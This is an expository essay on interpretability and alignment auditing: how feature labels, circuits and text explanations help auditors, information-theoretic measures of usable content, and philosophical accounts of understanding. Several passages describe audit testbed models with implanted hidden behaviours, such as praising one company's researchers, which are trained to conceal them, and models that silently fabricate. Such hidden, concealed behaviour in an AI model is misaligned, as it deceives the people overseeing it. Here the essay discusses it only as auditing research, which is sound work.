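# What makes an explanation of a neural network useful to an auditor beyond its informational content

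## Auditors and the explanations they are given

A neural network learns its behaviour from data. No programmer writes the steps by which it answers a question, and nobody can see those steps just by looking at the billions of numbers that make up the trained network. Interpretability researchers therefore produce labels, diagrams and texts that explain what goes on inside. Auditors, who may be people or AI agents, rely on these explanations when they examine a model to find unwanted behaviour, rule it out or report it. An explanation with false or missing information will serve an auditor badly, but it is less clear whether two explanations with the same information can differ in usefulness, and if so why.

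In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to check machine-written labels for 16,384 "features" of Gemma-2-9b, a language model that anyone can download. A feature is, roughly, an internal signal that responds to some pieces of text and not to others. Feature 13143 responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 responded to "state". The labels were accurate, and neither feature looked wrong on its own. But when one of the researchers read the examples for both on one screen, it became clear that feature 13143 covered the "sta" words except "state", a boundary that matched no concept. An auditor who searched for the prefix with feature 13143 alone would miss a common word and have no warning of it. The same gap would matter much more in a feature for threats of violence.

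Two reports on Gemma could contain exactly these labels and examples but order them differently. One lists the features numerically, which puts 112 other entries between 13143 and 13256, while the other prints similar features next to each other. An auditor could easily spot the gap in the grouped report but miss it in the numbered one.

The real case is only suggestive, because it is one expert's observation in a study without a control group. The software also added information when it arranged the features. It put the two on one screen because their directions inside the network were similar, so the pairing was a clue that neither label contained. Much of the difficulty in this subject is telling whether an effect comes from arranging the same facts differently or from adding a new one.

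Of the two imagined reports, the grouped one may only save the auditor time, since a patient reader of the long numbered list would eventually reach the same understanding. Or perhaps understanding why a network behaves as it does takes more than having the facts, and arranging them well supplies part of what is missing.

### Audits and auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a methodical examination, by someone qualified, of what an organisation does, builds, records and claims. It is meant to assure other people that the claims are true or that the organisation meets some standard. Auditors verify specific claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluate systems by measuring or describing their properties. The paper's proposal covers whole companies, including their information security and how managers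 make safety decisions. Explanations of a network matter most to a narrower part of this work, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in the model itself, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls alignment auditing.

In late 2026, several kinds of auditor do this work. Developers' own teams know the model best and have the fullest access to it, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed problems these tests uncovered. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are more independent than developers' teams but usually have less access. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, most third-party assessments still relied on public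 information and public products, and developers who gave assessors more access did so under individual contracts.

The newest kind of auditor is the investigator agent, a language model that uses a set of tools to audit another model. In AuditBench, the agent could always chat with its target. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one extra tool at a time, let it write 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and asked for ten guesses about what was wrong with the target. They ran each pairing of tool and target 16 times. A human team could not repeat an audit this way, because people who have learned the answer cannot audit the same model afresh.

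An auditor may have any of three tasks, and they ask different things of an explanation.

One task for an auditor is to find a behaviour that nobody has yet described. AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. The models are also trained not to disclose their behaviour. The auditor starts with no hypothesis, and Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. An explanation that suggests the right hypothesis is useful even if it doesn't prove that hypothesis.

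An auditor trying to rule out a suspected behaviour already has a hypothesis and wants to know that it is false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot confirm that the capability is absent, since the next test might reveal it. Examining the model's internals could in principle do better, but explanations of internal mechanisms are often incomplete, and an auditor who has traced one route to a behaviour may not know whether there are others. A hint is of little use for this task because the auditor needs to know what the explanation leaves out.

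Finally, auditors must report their findings so that board members, regulators and customers who were not present can rely on them. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that sets out the scope, reasoning and degree of assurance, with shortened versions for outsiders who may not see confidential details. Even when a report's conclusion is correct, the evidence it cites must support that conclusion. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write reports on 60 policy passages and supplied it with evidence about a network's internals that belonged to the wrong passage. In 39 reports, the account of the policy was largely right but the citations relied heavily on the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those 39 contained any warning that evidence was weak.

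### What there is to explain

A language model of the usual design, the transformer, breaks a text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an "attention" step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their results to what is already there:

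new list = old list + output of attention + output of MLP

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. In Gemma-2-9b, the list has 3,584 numbers. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers who have a model can observe every number in it exactly, change any of them and repeat any experiment perfectly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find it strange that researchers with this access still do not know what procedure the arithmetic carries out.

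Trying to work out what each entry in the list stands for mostly fails, because a single entry, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have entries and so spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure among the activations, most simply a direction. Its strength must predict the presence of some concept, and changing it must change the model's behaviour accordingly. Features are not labelled in the network, so anyone who explains a network in terms of them has already chosen a vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them.

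### The explanations an auditor receives

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network. It takes an activation x and rewrites it as a much longer list f of feature strengths, then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

The autoencoder learns the numbers in W, V, b and c, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It is trained to make the rebuilt activation x̂ close to x and to keep most of f at zero, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on a given input. Each column of V is one feature's direction. For the Gemma model, x has 3,584 entries and f has 16,384.

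These features have no names. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and proposes a label for what they have in common. For example, it would label a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" as mathematics, and one active on "freind" and "recieve" as spelling mistakes. Another language model then tests the label by using it to sort texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. The auditor receives the labels, the activation strengths and perhaps example texts.

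Someone has usually selected what the auditor sees. Sheshadri and colleagues found raw output too long and noisy for their agents, so they took 50 standard prompts, kept the 50 strongest features at each token and discarded positions where the features had no common theme. The autoencoder also makes its own divisions between features, as the "sta" case shows. These divisions are not necessarily faults. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of separate features for words that begin with an uppercase "L" and words that begin with a lowercase "l", which may suit some purposes better than a single feature.

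Unlike a list of features, a circuit shows how the parts of a network's computation connect. It represents a portion of that computation as a diagram in which the nodes are components or features and the arrows show how information passes between them. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recounts how researchers at OpenAI in 2021 studied a circuit that detects curves in an image classifier, aiming to describe its method in a form people could follow and to rebuild it from scratch in a new network. In language models, some circuits account for one ability across many prompts, while others trace how the model reached one answer to one prompt. Barez and colleagues caution that most current methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas the behaviour that concerns an auditor may develop over a whole conversation.

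Other methods translate an activation directly into prose. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, test one such method on auditing tasks, including whether it can catch a model silently fabricating. These methods are appealing because, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes, the auditor can read the description without having to interpret example texts.

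Finally, an auditor can read the model's own written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many language models write out before they answer. This requires no special tools, but the written steps are not guaranteed to be complete or to be the ones that led to the answer. Brundage and colleagues also expect some future solutions to be hard to understand even for an auditor with full access to the reasoning.

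### Content, faithfulness, form and grasp

To call any of these a good explanation is to run together four properties that can come apart.

An explanation's content is its set of claims about the network, regardless of wording or layout. This content can be incomplete even when the explanation is true and clear. For example, someone may explain that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris but leave out the other routes by which the network reaches the same answer.

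Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this from predicting the outputs correctly. For example, a network could add two numbers by recalling memorised sums, while a researcher explains it as carrying digits, the way children learn to add. The explanation would predict every answer but misdescribe how the network reaches it. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer match the network's activations over some range of inputs. The range matters to an auditor because an explanation that is faithful on ordinary prompts may not be faithful on the rare ones that bring out a hidden behaviour.

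Some authors use "faithful" more loosely. Kim and colleagues call a label faithful if it fits the texts that activate a feature, whether or not the network uses that feature. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures faithfulness by how closely a second model can rebuild an activation from its description, and expressly excludes the network's later computation. Even in the looser sense, a label can be specific and easy to understand without being faithful. The machine-written label "careful examination of records", for feature 582 of Gemma, has both qualities, but an expert who checked it against the feature's examples found several that did not fit.

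Form is how an explanation organises and presents its content, including the order, notation, grouping and choice of diagram or text. The numbered list that puts "sta" and "state" 112 entries apart fails only in form. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) offers some evidence that form, content and truth do not always improve together. With the usual training, text descriptions of activations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour, but they also had more unsupported details and more writing faults.

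Grasp, unlike the other three, depends on the reader as well as the explanation. In AuditBench, summaries of test conversations explicitly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator agents mistook it for sycophancy. People don't automatically do better. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) had three explanations of an AI system's prediction, with the relevant information for each question, but often clung to the one they found most intuitive and to their misreadings of it. A better layout might have helped some of them, so it is easy to mistake a problem with the explanation's form for a problem with the reader, or the reverse. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to keep the content fixed and either vary the layout across comparable readers or give the same layout to different readers.

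## When two explanations have the same content

An experimenter who wants to change an explanation's form but not its content needs a test for whether the content has stayed the same. Several tests exist, and they give different results in ordinary cases.

Suppose a classifier takes ten on/off inputs and approves or rejects an application. It approves when at least three of inputs 1 to 5 are on, except when inputs 7 and 9 are both on. That rule explains the classifier's decisions, and so does a table listing the decision for each of the 1,024 combinations of inputs. Anyone who has one can work out the other, though getting from the table to the rule takes patience.

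Now suppose an auditor wants to know whether inputs 7 and 8 can each affect the decision. With the rule, the auditor can tell almost at once. Input 8 does not appear in the rule, so it cannot affect the decision. Input 7 does appear, and a case where it matters is easy to find. When inputs 1, 2, 3 and 9 are on, switching on input 7 turns an approval into a rejection.

To find out from the table whether an input influences the decision, the auditor has to compare rows that differ only in that input. There are 512 such pairs for each input. For input 7, the decision differs in 128 pairs, so an auditor who checks pairs at random will find a difference after about four tries on average. For input 8, it differs in none, and an auditor with no other knowledge of the classifier has to compare all 512 pairs to rule out an influence.

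A table with its rows in numerical order is easier to use than the rule when an auditor wants the decision on one particular application. The auditor can go straight to that application's row and read off the answer. With the rule, the auditor has to count the first five inputs and then check the exception.

### Tests that leave the reader out

Under the logical test, two explanations have the same content if the same conclusions follow from both. The rule and the table pass, as long as both include the assumption that the classifier has only these ten inputs and always gives the same output for the same inputs. The test doesn't limit how long a deduction can take, so the axioms of geometry have the same content as the axioms plus every theorem that can be proved from them.

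Another test is whether each explanation can be translated into the other without loss. It works for diagrams and lists as well as sentences. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces it to a 1978 paper by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Simon saw that any attempt to state what a representation means produces another representation, but that we can check, without stating what either means, whether two representations can be constructed from each other. Waszek's example is a university that shelves its student files by student number and later reshelves them by name. The archivists could turn either arrangement into the other, so both contain the same information. But under the old system, when a student forgot their number, someone had to go through the files one by one.

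A third approach measures the amount of information in bits, using Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The Shannon information that X carries about Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the average uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If two explanations translate into each other without loss, they carry equal Shannon information about everything. The reverse does not hold for a single Y. Suppose an auditor has no idea whether input 7 matters or whether input 8 does. A report that settles the question about input 7 and a report that settles the one about input 8 each carry one bit about the pair of answers, yet they have no content in common.

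All of these tests put the rule and the table on a par. None of them registers the 512 comparisons.

### Informational and computational equivalence

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, drew a distinction that applies to the rule and the table. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer from each one all the information in the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference a reader can draw quickly and easily from one can also be drawn quickly and easily from the other. Larkin and Simon admit that "easily" and "quickly" are not precise. How easy an inference is depends on the reader's procedures for searching the page, recognising what is relevant and drawing conclusions, so they count these procedures as part of the representation.

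Larkin and Simon's main example is a mechanics problem with three pulleys, some ropes and two weights, in which the solver has to find the ratio of the weights that keeps the system in balance. They wrote the problem out as a list of formal sentences, then rewrote it so that each piece of information had a location, as in a drawing. The solver can use the same four rules of physics on both versions and reach the answer, five to one, in seven steps. But a solver who uses the list has to look at 138 items along the way, because the facts needed for one step are far apart. In the version with locations, those facts are at the current location or next to it, so the solver hardly has to search.

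Some of the rules apply only if a weight hangs from no other rope, and the only way to confirm this from a list is to read all of it. The two steps with such a condition account for 56 of the 138 items, for much the same reason that input 8 takes so much work to rule out from the table.

In a second example, from geometry, the difficulty is recognition more than search. The problem describes lines and where they cross, but the theorems needed to solve it are about angles and triangles, which the problem doesn't list. Larkin and Simon had to add 40 items to their list to make these explicit, compared with five for the geometric reasoning itself. Someone looking at a diagram sees the angles immediately. Similarly, a peak or a smooth curve is obvious on a graph but not in a table of the same coordinates.

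The counts in both examples come from working through the problems by hand or by program, not from experiments on people, and Larkin and Simon assumed that the eye picks out angles and triangles with almost no effort. Waszek also objects that they modelled one use of a diagram rather than the diagram itself. That use is moving from an object to whatever touches it, and a suitable table could serve it just as well. Someone else might use the same drawing to spot a symmetry, and an expert may see patterns in it that a novice has to work out. Waszek concludes that we can compare the computational merits of two representations only relative to a particular way of using them.

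This seems right, and Larkin and Simon concede much of it when they write that diagrams help only readers who know the procedures for using them. So whether the rule or the table is computationally better depends on who is using it and what question they want to answer.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the reader into the measure of information itself. Their "V-information" is

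I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

X is what the reader receives, such as an explanation, and Y is what the reader wants to know. V is the set of forecasting methods the reader can use. Each method takes X, or takes nothing, and gives a probability for every possible answer. The penalty for a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. This is zero if the reader was certain and right, one bit if the reader gave the true answer 50%, and more if the reader was confident and wrong. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty any method in V can achieve with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. The difference is the V-information, which measures how much X helps this kind of reader. If V contains every possible method, V-information is the same as Shannon information.

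The ten-input classifier shows how usable information can differ from informational content. Suppose an auditor must judge, for each of many such classifiers, whether input 8 matters. It matters in half of them, and where it does, it changes the decision in 128 of the 512 pairs. Without an explanation, the auditor can only assign a probability of 50%, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the auditor has rules that mention only the inputs that matter, the answer is certain, so H_V(Y|X) is zero and the usable information is 1 bit.

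Suppose the auditor instead gets tables, with time to compare only four random pairs in each. If input 8 matters, the auditor will miss it about 32% of the time. So when the four pairs show no difference, which happens with 66% of the classifiers, there is still a 24% chance that input 8 matters, or 0.79 bits of uncertainty. When a pair does differ, no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.66 × 0.79, or about 0.52 bits, so the tables contain only 0.48 bits of usable information for this auditor, compared with the full bit for an auditor who has time for all 512 comparisons.

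Turning the table into the rule therefore raises the usable information. In Shannon's theory such a gain is impossible. For any processing step t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data processing inequality, which holds because Shannon's theory places no limit on what an observer can compute, so anything the observer could learn from t(X) was already available from X. A real reader, however, may be unable to compute t. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the message and its encrypted version carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. For an ordinary reader, the encrypted version is almost useless until someone decrypts it. Similarly, the person who works out the rule from the table makes the table's information easier for the auditor to use.

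*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network's internal representation may also contain a lot of information about something but encode it so nonlinearly that a simpler model can use little of it.

Usable information can also change for one kind of reader but not another. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) analysed over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings contained 0.143 bits more information that a language model could use to predict whether an AI agent would select the product, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with people, the information that humans could use hardly changed. The listings themselves had changed, so this does not compare two forms of the same content, and the human measure concerned people's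 choices rather than the agent's. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can become more usable for an investigator agent without becoming more usable for a human auditor.

### Structure that a limited observer can find

Calculating usable information requires choosing the question Y first. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require a question. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

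The definition imagines describing the data X in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns a probability to each possible version of the data, and the second is whatever extra detail is needed to pin down the actual version. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one for which the two parts together are shortest:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

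Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits for the extra detail. Epiplexity is the length of P*. Finzi and colleagues call the remaining detail time-bounded entropy because it looks random to this observer.

Random noise has almost no epiplexity and a lot of time-bounded entropy. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks like noise to any observer with a realistic time limit, even though a short program and a short secret key produced it.

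Someone who knew only that the classifier approves 384 of the 1,024 rows would need about 977 bits to record which ones. A short program that applies the rule to the inputs leaves nothing else to record, so the rule accounts for more or less all the structure in the table.

The order of the data can also affect this measure, whereas it cannot affect Shannon information. Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although the total Shannon information is the same in both directions. This gives some support to the idea that a grouped list of features is better than a numbered one, but the evidence is about training a model, not reading a report.

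Epiplexity has two drawbacks as a measure of what an explanation offers an auditor. First, Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure whether structure is relevant to a given task, so an explanation could be rich in structure unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. Second, the time limit in the definition applies to running the program, not to finding it. An auditor who has only the table must still discover the rule, and epiplexity doesn't account for the hours this might take.

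### What follows from the choice of test

If "content" means the information that this reader can use to answer this question, two explanations with the same content will, almost by definition, leave the reader about equally able to answer. The reader may still do better with one than the other, because H_V(Y|X) assumes the best method available to the reader, and a tired or careless auditor may use a worse one. V-information is also an average over many cases. Frey and Ethayarajh use a version for single cases, which can be negative when the reader would have done better ignoring what they were given.

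On the tests that leave the reader out, equal content with unequal grasp is common, and any long enough table supplies an example.

Neither result shows whether form contributes to understanding. Form appears to have no effect if every gain in usability counts as a gain in content, and an enormous effect if the example is an encrypted message. The claim that form matters is worth arguing about only if its notion of content does not already include the reader's abilities. The philosopher Josh Hunt's argument about equivalent reformulations needs such a notion, and so do experiments meant to vary only the form of an explanation. Lossless translation is probably the most practical choice, because an experimenter can check it by converting one version into the other and back.

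An auditor who knows no Finnish can use almost none of an audit report translated into Finnish, but it would be odd to conclude that the Finnish version contains less information about the network. Anyone who equates content with usable information has to accept something like that conclusion or allow the reader a dictionary. If the reader has a dictionary, the amount of content depends on how good the dictionary is and how much time the reader has.

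A change of symbols is a milder version of the same case. Larkin and Simon claim that Serbs and Croats, whose languages are almost the same when spoken, could read each other's newspapers only with great difficulty because one language used the Cyrillic alphabet and the other the Roman. They add that even someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle with Russian in Roman letters. So a purely notational change can make a text harder to read even for someone who knows all the symbols. But replacing "input 7" with "applicant's postcode" is not purely notational, since the new name gives the auditor information that the number did not.

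A change of emphasis is harder to classify. "Input 7 can change the decision" and "Even input 7 can change the decision" are true in the same circumstances, so they pass the logical test if we count only what the sentences strictly state. But "even" suggests that input 7 was not supposed to matter. If the writer uses the word only for inputs that the company's policy excludes, it carries Shannon information about the policy, and a translation that drops it changes the content as well as the form.

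Changing an explanation's layout can also leave its content unchanged. If a reader with the original version and unlimited time could have produced the new one, the rearrangement added no Shannon information. Such a reader could put feature labels in alphabetical order, but could not have produced Kim and colleagues' pairing of "sta" with "state", because it relied on directions inside the network that nobody could have worked out from the labels and example texts.

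### Equivalent descriptions of a network

The raw weights of a network and a description of one of its circuits are not equivalent on any of the reader-independent tests, but the relation between them is more orderly than a simple difference in content. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables together with functions that determine the value of each variable from the others. The description H fits the network L if, for every permitted intervention i, such as forcing a variable to take some value,

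τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here ω maps an intervention on the network to the matching intervention on the description, and τ translates the network's values into the description's. We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the description. The description then preserves facts about what would happen under these interventions as well as what does happen.

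Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with four inputs, eight hidden units and one output that implements a simple circuit. The circuit checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and then whether those two results agree. The circuit can be derived from the weights, but the weights can't be derived from the circuit because other weights could implement it. An auditor given the circuit therefore has less content than one given the weights, but can see at a glance what the network computes. In practice, circuit descriptions are usually only approximate, so an auditor who prefers them may be accepting some error.

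Even a lossless translation can alter what an auditor concludes. Geiger and colleagues compare this circuit with another whose first step also checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, but whose second step computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies that answer. The two intermediate values in either circuit can be calculated from the two in the other, so translating between them loses no information. But if an auditor reverses the result of the first step, the output changes in the original circuit and stays the same in the other. The circuits respond to interventions in the same way only if we translate a simple change to one into a more complicated change to the other. Whether an auditor finds that a particular step matters therefore depends on how the explanation divides up the computation.

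*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines when two interpretations are equivalent. In the paper, an interpretation is a higher-level account of how a network performs a task, and its implementations are all the circuits it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other. Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations because one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit many circuits. The result also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. The most detailed interpretation of a circuit is the circuit itself, which they note is not very useful, while the least detailed treats the whole network as a single step and fits any circuit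 with the right outputs.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by altering parts of each network that play no role in the task. They then check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own altered copy more than those of the other network. If the two networks can't be told apart this way, they get a high "congruity" score.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list and two rely on counting. They built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Networks that used the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between networks that used different sorting procedures, but 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. They also tested real language models from two families on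 identifying who receives the drink in a sentence about John and Mary. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

The 600 small networks make nearly the same decisions but reach them in different ways. The rule for the ten-input classifier covers only the decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether a network counts the first five inputs or has memorised the table therefore needs more information than the rule contains, however it is laid out.

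Sun and Toneva describe interpretations as "human-understandable", but their formal definition doesn't require this. A sorting procedure written in plain steps and the same procedure written in a notation that no auditor can read would count as the same interpretation.

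## Having explanatory information and understanding it

Suppose three auditors receive the same correct description of the small circuit in Geiger and colleagues' example. The network takes four inputs, such as digits, and answers yes or no. Component A checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, component B checks whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and component C answers yes if A and B reach the same result.

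The memoriser believes this description but can only recite it. The predictor can use it to work out the network's answers. Given the digits 5, 5, 2 and 9, she sees that the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer will be no. The intervener can make the same predictions and can also say what would happen if someone removed component A, so that C always received "no match" in place of A's output. The network would then answer yes exactly when inputs 3 and 4 differ, whatever inputs 1 and 2 are.

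The predictor doesn't need to know this. She only has to notice that the network outputs yes when both pairs match or neither does. The same summary fits the other circuit that Geiger and colleagues discuss, in which removing the first component would change nothing.

Philosophers of science disagree about which of these auditors understand why the network answers as it does, and about whether the intervener has anything besides more facts that the others lack.

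### Information about why something happened

In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Peter Railton (1981) considers how a short, informal remark can explain anything when a full scientific explanation would run to many pages. He describes an "ideal explanatory text", a complete account of an event's causes, the mechanisms at work and the laws behind them. Such a text might be infinitely long, and nobody will ever write one, but a remark gives explanatory information to the extent that it helps someone answer questions about the text correctly. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" gives one central feature of the text, though it leaves out radioactive decay and the workings of the counter. "The particle decayed because it was unstable" gives less, but we can still learn from it that nothing hit the particle.

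The philosopher David Lewis similarly argued in "Causal Explanation" (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning the events that caused it, the events that caused those, and so on. This information can be negative, such as the fact that a certain kind of event was not among the causes. An auditor who wants to rule out a suspected cause needs this kind of information.

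Neither definition depends on how the information is presented. For Railton, "son" and "male offspring" give the same information even though they may take different amounts of signal to transmit, so he did not mean Shannon's measure. He assumed a reader who understands every concept and term in the explanation and the ideal text, and lacks only knowledge of what the text contains. He also warned against confusing explanatory virtues with other merits, such as being easier to confirm, apply or translate into modern Greek. If a clearer version of the circuit description turned memorisers into predictors, Railton would presumably call it easier to apply but no better as an explanation.

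Lewis noticed that correct information can be unhelpful to the person who receives it, for example because it is jumbled or there is more of it than they can handle. But he didn't think this problem was specific to explanation. The same could happen with information about any large and complicated structure, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network.

Some researchers in explainable AI take nearly the opposite position. According to Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo's *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), Hoffman and colleagues hold that explanations arise from interactions and are not properties of statements, so what counts as an explanation depends on the learner's needs, knowledge and goals. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected to views that make explanation entirely a matter of context. According to Lloyd and Anderson's *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993),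 he argued that such views cannot account for which factors are objectively relevant, and he recommended Railton's two concepts instead. Auditors have good reason to side with Salmon, because a false account of a network could suit a reader's needs and background and still mislead them.

Railton also held that we understand why something happened to the extent that we could, at least in principle, produce its ideal text, and that science aims at the ability to fill in any part of such a text. The memoriser can recite one part, while the intervener can supply parts that the description doesn't spell out. But this standard is too easy to meet for neural networks, because anyone who has a network's weights could in principle compute every step that led to an output and still not understand the network.

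### Grasping a correct explanation

On the usual account, understanding requires a reader to grasp an explanation as well as have it. Michael Strevens, a leading defender of this account, holds that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. He sums up part of this in a slogan that Wei quotes in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026): "No understanding without explanation." Philosophers often call this account the received view, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt it for neural networks.

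Grasping is supposed to be more than knowing that a sentence is true. Wei gives the standard example of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot explain how. The memoriser is like this child. The intervener grasps the description. The predictor is a borderline case, since she grasps how the answer depends on the inputs but perhaps not how the components produce it. The received view gives sensible verdicts here, but only because we already have a rough idea of what grasping involves. It gives an examiner no method for finding out whether an auditor has grasped something.

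Peter Lipton rejected the slogan. He pointed out that explanations are valuable because they give us knowledge of causes, of what had to happen or could have happened, and of how different phenomena fit together. We can sometimes get such knowledge in other ways, such as by handling a physical model. An auditor who spent weeks strengthening and weakening a network's features might develop a sense of what causes what without being able to put it into words.

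In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Kareem Khalifa accepts that people can understand things without an explanation, but argues that some correct and reasonably good explanation would always give them more understanding. He supports this by going through Lipton's examples and does not claim to have proved it. Whether or not he is right, an auditor has a practical reason to want an explanation, because nobody else can check or rely on the auditor's unexplained sense of how a model behaves.

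### Khalifa's degrees of understanding

Khalifa's later book, *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. He defines the "explanatory nexus" of a fact as all its correct explanations together with the relations between them. Other things being equal, whoever grasps more of the nexus understands the fact better. A person's grasp is more complete if it covers more explanations and relations, covers ones that matter more, or is more detailed. Khalifa doesn't offer a way to combine these criteria, and two people can each do better on a different one.

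The relations between causes matter because two people may know the same causes but disagree about how they connect, or not know. One factor might work only through another, the two might be independent, or a third factor might cause both. An auditor who intervenes on a network relies on this knowledge to work out, for example, what happens without component A. The auditor has to know whether A affects the answer only through C and whether B depends on A.

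Khalifa also cares about a person's grounds for accepting an explanation. The person's grasp of it is better the closer it comes to scientific knowledge, which people reach by considering plausible alternative explanations, comparing them with the best available evidence and methods, and believing accordingly. The intervener may fall short here, because if he took the description on trust, he has not ruled out the other circuit, which gives the same answer as the described one on every input. An auditor who removed component A and watched the answers change would hold the same belief on better grounds.

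Khalifa's scale runs from minimal understanding, which requires only believing a correct explanation, to ideal understanding, which nobody could improve on. Where ordinary claims to understand fall between these depends on the context. Khalifa knows little more about why his car moves than that he has to press the pedal, which counts as understanding on the road but not in a repair shop. On this scale, the memoriser has minimal understanding. That might be enough for someone who only has to file the description in the right place, but hardly for someone who has to approve the release of a model.

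Wei turns this scale into a formal logic, with levels that run from minimal understanding through everyday and scientific understanding to the ideal. Suppose a forest fire has four possible explanations: lightning, arson, a campfire and a fault in a power line. In Wei's logic, the claim that one of the four explains the fire is itself an explanation, but it gets a lower grade than each of the four because it doesn't specify the cause. The same rule would apply to many audit reports. An auditor who reports that a behaviour came from either the training data or the system prompt has given an explanation, but a less specific one than either alternative would be.

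### What someone who understands can do

Other philosophers explain grasping in terms of abilities. Stephen Grimm regards understanding as a kind of knowledge of causes, but he thinks that grasping how an effect depends on its cause means being able to work out how a change in the cause would alter the effect. Someone who understands can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

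The memoriser cannot answer any such questions about the circuit, but the predictor can answer some of them. For example, she can work out that if the last digit had been 2 instead of 9, both pairs would have matched and the answer would have been yes. So she understands how the answer depends on the inputs. Only the intervener can also answer questions about the components. A circuit description is meant to answer questions of this kind, since an auditor who wanted to know only about inputs and outputs could run the network.

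Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), lists six abilities. If q is the reason why p, then someone who understands why p can, at least to some extent:

- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
- conclude that p, or that p is likely, from the information that q;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, where a slightly different reason q′ leads to a slightly different result p′;
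- give the right explanation, q, when told that p;
- give the right explanation, q′, when told that p′.

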